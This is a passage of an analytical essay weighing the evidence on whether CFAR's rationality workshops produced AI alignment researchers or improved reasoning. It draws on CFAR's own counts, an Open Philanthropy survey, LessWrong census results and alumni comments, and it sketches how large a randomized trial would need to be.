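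The 58% figure is the share of researchers who had attended a workshop, not the share of attendees who became researchers. CFAR counts 1,317 alumni, and Salamon puts the number of guests at all programs of four and a half days or more at about 1,900. Both totals include some people who came after 2019. The 38 researchers make up 2–3% of attendees on either count. This low share isn't good evidence that the workshops failed, since most people who came to a mainline workshop had no plans to do alignment research.

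To find out whether workshops made people more likely to become researchers, we would need to know how many similar people attended and did something else. If 58% of everyone seriously considering alignment research in those years had been to a CFAR workshop, we would expect 58% of the researchers to have attended even if the workshops had no effect. Attendance may also have been high among interested people who never became researchers, since the field was small and had close ties to CFAR. CFAR didn't say whether the 38 attended before or after they started working in the field, so some may already have been working in it.

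The figure of 15 is more useful because CFAR tried to assess whether its workshops had played a causal role. It claimed that they had for at least 15 researchers, only about 40% of those who had attended. Each of the 15 should also count as only a fraction of an added researcher. If that fraction is between a tenth and a half, as Taylor's and LaVictoire's guesses would suggest, the workshops added about two to eight researchers to the 66. The number could be higher if several cases were as clear as Fallenstein's. For a nonprofit with a small staff, even a few extra researchers in a field this size would be a substantial achievement.

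CFAR also reported that 12 AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and that AIRCS seemed to have played a non-trivial role in nine of these cases. Three of the 12 had since left, two of them from internships, and were not working as alignment researchers. CFAR expected more graduates to follow, because earlier programs had often taken a couple of years to show their effects. It didn't say how many people had attended AIRCS, so the success rate is unknown. The 12 may also overlap with the 38, since AIRCS graduates had gone to several of the same organizations. MIRI had hired six, but it was running the workshops partly to find staff and might have found some of these people another way without AIRCS.

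CFAR conceded that counterfactuals are hard to estimate, so the figures of 15 and nine are best treated as rough. It also said that career changes were only part of its purpose. It aimed to pass on "a particular set of epistemic norms", meaning habits of forming and checking beliefs, and guessed that effects other than career changes made up about half of its impact. The career counts would miss those effects, but CFAR admitted that its evidence for them was "less legible" and offered no measurements of them.

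In its progress report, CFAR promised to explain the career estimates in a document called "2019 Impact Data". On December 30, 2019, CFAR's executive director told readers to expect posts "soon from Dan Keys about metrics" (Telleen-Lawton, 2019, *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser*). CFAR does not appear to have published the document. Its archive of updates lists nothing like it through December 2020, but the archive is incomplete and omits the progress report. CFAR's December 2020 newsletter described the canceled workshops and a staff sabbatical but did not mention impact data.

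Without the document, it isn't clear whether CFAR asked the 38 researchers about its influence or relied on its staff's memory, or how small a role could count as "non-trivial". CFAR does not appear to have published a newer count. When it announced its new workshops in September 2025, CFAR asked readers what data it should collect to measure its impact.

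## Evidence from outside CFAR, and the missing controlled study

### Open Philanthropy's survey

CFAR surveyed its alumni about what had become of them. In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy instead surveyed people with promising careers about what had led them there. It invited 242 people, and 217 of them (about 90%) filled out the survey, which probably took most of them around three hours. Most respondents were working on, or interested in working on, longtermist causes, which aim to improve the far future. These were mainly risks from advanced AI, biosecurity, and building up the effective altruism community.

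Respondents first wrote about anything since the age of 11 that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background. They then chose the four most important factors. They saw a list of 34 organizations, written works and discussion groups, including CFAR, only after this. They rated how much each had helped or hindered them, and named the three that had helped most. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 10 points for helping a lot, 3 for helping and 1 for helping slightly, and subtracted as many for hindering. It also counted how many people mentioned each influence, then recalculated the scores with more weight on people whose careers its advisors thought most valuable.

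CFAR did well on some of these scores and less well on others. Rose's overview of the results, *Introduction & Takeaways*, put it in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong. The first tier had seven members, including the career advice organization 80,000 Hours and local effective altruism groups. CFAR came fourth in the unweighted count of top-four factors, the score least affected by prompting. But fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named it, so a few different answers could have moved it several places.

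That ranking is better evidence than CFAR's own counts in one respect, because CFAR didn't choose the respondents and they could have named anything. It doesn't show how often a workshop helps, because people who had attended one and gone on to do something else were mostly not in the sample. Open Philanthropy didn't adjust the scores for an organization's size or cost. The scores also don't separate the programs. When someone named AIRCS or MSFP, Open Philanthropy gave half the credit to CFAR and half to MIRI, as Salamon had recommended.

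The answers were also somewhat unstable. Open Philanthropy looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% named one influence as a top factor but, after seeing the list, preferred another they hadn't named. Because people's accounts of what shaped their lives can change during a single survey, CFAR's smaller claims about its influence, such as a 15% gain in productivity, deserve considerable doubt.

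Open Philanthropy was also not a neutral surveyor. It had funded CFAR since 2016, and it could see who gave each answer. Some of the advisors who suggested people to invite worked at organizations on the list, and CFAR's leaders, among others, commented on the design. People close to CFAR may therefore have been more likely to be invited. But Open Philanthropy had good reason to want accurate answers, because it wanted the results to guide its own grants. It also asked respondents to criticize freely, even if they had only a gut feeling.

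Open Philanthropy classed ten of the 34 influences as rationalist. Respondents were more likely to dislike these than the others, and more likely to say they had been a hindrance. There were exceptions, but Open Philanthropy didn't say whether CFAR was one of them.

Most of the effects that respondents described probably happened between 2015 and 2018, so the survey provides little evidence about CFAR's later work. Open Philanthropy also shared the questionnaire with CFAR, which wanted to use it to survey people it chose itself. CFAR does not appear to have published the answers.

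### A grantmaker's view

Funders have also judged CFAR without measuring anything. In March 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, gave CFAR $150,000, the largest of its 21 grants in that round. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, explained why in the fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report. He thought the introductory workshops had spread standards of good reasoning through the community, made some participants much more competent, and led people with a passing interest to form close friendships in the field.

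Habryka put most weight on the standards of reasoning. Arguments about AI risk are hard to test by experiment, he wrote, so they could only catch on among people who were used to evaluating long chains of reasoning. He cited double crux as a CFAR idea that had improved how the community argued. CFAR later claimed this benefit too, but it is very hard to check, because members of a community would struggle to tell whether they had become better at following unusual arguments or merely more receptive to them.

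He had serious doubts about CFAR's future. The founders and many other early staff had left or stepped back, and the remaining staff seemed to find the introductory workshops unexciting. He also thought they cared less than their predecessors about forming true beliefs and more about productivity. One reason for making the grant anyway was that CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser while it investigated its mistakes over a community dispute panel. Without the grant, it might have had to lay people off.

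Habryka knew CFAR well partly because he worked in the same building and was technically its employee, since CFAR provided administrative support to LessWrong. He disclosed these ties. His doubts are more informative than his praise because he had little to gain from voicing them. His doubts also suggest that results from CFAR's early years may not carry over to later workshops with other instructors.

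### The LessWrong census

LessWrong's readers are a natural comparison group for CFAR's alumni because they share many of the same interests and mostly haven't attended a workshop. A volunteer runs a census of them, and in *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024) hoped to find a way to test basic rationality skills. An attempt the year before had used the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. The volunteer called that attempt clumsy and didn't think it had produced a good signal.

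The 2024 census had 279 respondents, of whom only 18 had been to a full workshop of three days or more and another six to at least one class. Respondents said how comfortable they felt using certain techniques. Of those with some experience of CFAR, 7 of 19 (37%) were very comfortable with goal factoring, compared with 19 of 169 others (11%). For "units of exchange" (putting things like time and money on a common scale), 4 of 14 people who had done a full workshop (29%) were very comfortable, compared with 32 of 169 who had done none (19%).

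The gap for goal factoring is unlikely to be due to chance, but it isn't surprising. Goal factoring is CFAR's own name for a technique it teaches, so alumni are bound to recognize it more often. The result is some evidence that they remember the class, and much weaker evidence that they use the technique well. The gap for units of exchange could easily be due to chance. In both cases, as the organizer acknowledged, the workshops may have attracted people who were already comfortable with techniques like these.

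The census also reported that alumni were much more comfortable than other respondents with calibration, the skill of matching one's confidence to how often one is right. Those figures must be wrong, because they show 81 people without CFAR experience as "not at all" comfortable, when only 51 people in the whole census gave that answer.

A test with right answers would be more useful. The organizer calculated an average Brier score of 0.21 for 80 people who made predictions in the 2023 census, a little better than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Regular meetup attendees and people who had read nearly all of LessWrong's core essays scored about the same. The organizer gave no separate score for CFAR alumni. The 2024 census tested for the conjunction fallacy again by asking half of the respondents about two events separately and the other half about both together. Each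 half would include only about nine workshop alumni, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The organizer launched another census the next year, still hoping to learn what makes people more rational, according to *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025).

### Looking back

When CFAR announced in 2025 that it would run workshops again, former staff and participants argued in the comments about the old ones. Salamon wrote that the curriculum was "fairly cool, but didn't feedback its way to superpowers", and that many things had been disappointing compared with CFAR's hopes. But she also thought that much had gone very well. She said people had made friends, started businesses and found partners, and many had told her that a workshop had taught them to notice and change habits that weren't working.

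Several alumni agreed that the workshops had helped them. One, who later joined the staff, said they had become lastingly more confident after realizing that they could keep working on their own problems. Another said their thinking had benefited a lot and guessed that most people who like reading LessWrong would be glad they went. Others were less sure that the techniques were responsible. One person who attended a free workshop in Prague in 2022 enjoyed it, but thought the material resembled an ordinary time-management course combined with group coaching, and suspected that some of the benefit came from the commitment of turning up and, for most people, paying.

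One reply shows a problem with using the number of career changes to measure CFAR's success. The commenter, who had attended about ten years earlier, said CFAR was what finally got them to study how to contribute to AI *capabilities*, meaning making AI systems more powerful. They now thought this had been a bad thing to do and weren't sure they had since made up for it. If this account is right, the workshop got someone to act on their goals, but the result was the opposite of what CFAR's donors were paying for.

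Sabien, who had worked at CFAR for three years, was the harshest critic. He said he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending, because some staff had agendas that could take priority over participants' interests. He thought this hadn't been a problem for at least 95% of participants. He felt unable to give details, which makes the charge hard to assess, as another commenter told him. Salamon disagreed about how staff had treated people. She said she had felt a duty of care and had generally told participants when she was interested in recruiting them for AI safety.

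Someone who had helped run AIRCS described the tension more concretely. Staff would spend days in personal conversation with participants, trying to help them, and then decide fairly quickly in a meeting that some weren't good enough for MIRI. The commenter thought the staff had handled this well overall and knew of nobody they had exploited or treated badly. The website had said openly that the workshops were for recruitment. As far as the commenter knew, most of the participants who were unhappy with the workshop felt that it had wasted their time.

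Salamon did suspect that a number of participants had suffered "subtle damage" to their skills and outlook that neither they nor CFAR could easily track. Another former participant, who had found CFAR very helpful, thought that its events had fairly often made people's thinking worse because newcomers deferred to the group. Neither offered numbers, and such harm would probably be hard to measure, since someone who has started deferring too much may well report that their thinking has improved.

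The most serious harm was manic or psychotic episodes. Salamon knew of two full episodes during or shortly after a workshop, among about 1,800 people who had attended events of four and a half days or longer. Both people had previously had milder episodes or something like them, and one had taken cannabis at the workshop. For comparison, she knew of one episode among people who had been accepted and had committed to come but hadn't yet attended.

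That comparison has some value because the two groups are mostly the same people, since nearly everyone who attends was first in the waiting group. But Salamon didn't say how long people typically waited, and with one case in one group and two in the other, chance could explain almost any pattern. CFAR would also be less likely to hear about an episode that began a month after someone went home. It now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to talk to a psychiatrist first.

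Studies of successful people will miss nearly all of this, as CFAR acknowledged about its own interviews. Rose pointed out that Open Philanthropy's sample would have excluded anyone an organization had put off effective altruism entirely, though it might have included people who were only partly put off. Finding the people whom workshops harmed would require following up with everyone who attended, including those who have stopped answering CFAR's emails.

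### From Prague to the restart

CFAR could have done this with the four workshops it held in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. CFAR's own account, *2022 Czech Workshops* (Kingsley 2025), called them successful and said they had helped to refine its direction. In August 2023, someone evaluating the workshops asked in *Help Needed* for help with a follow-up survey. The evaluator planned to ask participants whether their approach or thinking had changed significantly, perhaps extend the survey to all alumni, and publish the results if time allowed. Nobody commented, and no results appear to have been published. When the Prague participant asked in 2025 what CFAR had learned, nobody seems to have answered.

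The first two new workshops were pilots, one in California from 5 to 9 November 2025 and the other near Austin, Texas, from 21 to 25 January 2026. About half of each was classic material. The newer parts drew on subjects such as craftsmanship and where people get the energy for hard work. CFAR said it had tested the newer parts much less than the old classes. So even a good study of the 2014 workshops would be only a rough guide to what participants get now.

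CFAR did not announce any measure of success for the pilots, and it does not appear to have published results from either. When it asked for ideas about data, the census organizer suggested that groups that teach rationality and groups that don't, such as ordinary blog meetups, all ask their attendees the same questions, so that each group could serve as a comparison for the others. Another commenter offered to run data puzzles with known right answers at both pilots. Salamon liked the idea but wasn't sure that working on laptops would fit with being "fully present", which she thought was part of what made workshops effective. Testing participants a week before the retreat and a month after it would avoid this problem.

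CFAR's refund offer could also provide a fairly reliable statistic that is easy to collect, the share of participants who decide, two weeks after returning home, that the workshop wasn't worth the money. Turning down a refund means giving up several thousand dollars, so it is stronger evidence that someone valued the workshop than a rating of 9 out of 10, which costs nothing to give.

### What a controlled study would take

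None of this evidence replaces a comparison between people who attended and similar people who didn't. CFAR has made only one such comparison using random assignment, with 32 people. This gap is common among AI safety programs, which have generally not published follow-ups of the applicants they reject.

How big would a proper trial need to be? Take conscientiousness, which rose by 0.24 standard deviations in the 2015 study. Suppose that the workshop caused all of that rise, and that the trial simply compares the two groups' scores a year later. The number of people needed in each group is

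n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With d = 0.24, n is about 270 per group. If 31% of people drop out, as they did in 2015, each group has to start with nearly 400, and CFAR would need 16 full workshops for the group that attends.

The trial would need far fewer people if everyone were surveyed beforehand and the groups were compared on how much each person changed. Measured that way, the 2015 gain had an effect size of about 0.39, so the trial would need a little over 100 people in each group. To allow for dropout, it would have to start with 150 in each, which means six workshops for the workshop group. CFAR surveyed 196 incoming participants in the 15 months of the 2015 study, so it once had enough participants to fill that group in about a year. If the workshop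 caused only half of the 2015 gain, though, the trial would need four times as many people.

Keys's objection to making willing people wait a year is reasonable for a small nonprofit that depends on fees. If 150 people wait a year at the old price of $3,900, CFAR postpones up to $585,000 of income. If a fifth of them then lose interest, it loses about $117,000 for good. That is a lot for CFAR, but only a little over a tenth of what Open Philanthropy granted it in 2016, so a funder who wanted the answer could have covered the loss. When a workshop has more suitable applicants than beds, CFAR has to turn some away anyway, so choosing among them by lot costs almost nothing.

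The objection is stronger for AIRCS and MSFP. If a workshop can bring a researcher like Garrabrant into the field half a year early, making such people wait would destroy much of the value the trial was meant to measure. CFAR could admit its most promising applicants directly and randomize the rest, but this would exclude the people it believes it helped most, since its staff had recognized most of its highest-impact alumni as promising when they first arrived. A trial could therefore provide a good deal of evidence about ordinary participants' habits and reasoning without losing too much of the workshops' value, but much less about whether CFAR produces alignment researchers.

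Another design would be easier on applicants because the control group would also get something. In a later discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, a commenter proposed giving CFAR money to put its material online and then randomly assigning people either to read it or to attend a workshop. Habryka said he would be open to helping with such a trial, though he expected the written material to do little by itself. Since CFAR's handbook is free, the trial would measure what people gain by paying for a workshop instead of reading. Some people in the control group would probably never open the material, but the trial would still have to count them.

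CFAR could also randomize only *when* people attend, without turning anyone away. The two pilots were about ten weeks apart. CFAR could have randomly assigned applicants who could make either date to one of them, then given everyone the same reasoning test in early January, when only half had attended a workshop. This would not measure effects on careers, and any effect it found might fade later. With 25 people in each group, one pair of workshops could reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations. Eight pairs could reliably detect an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations.
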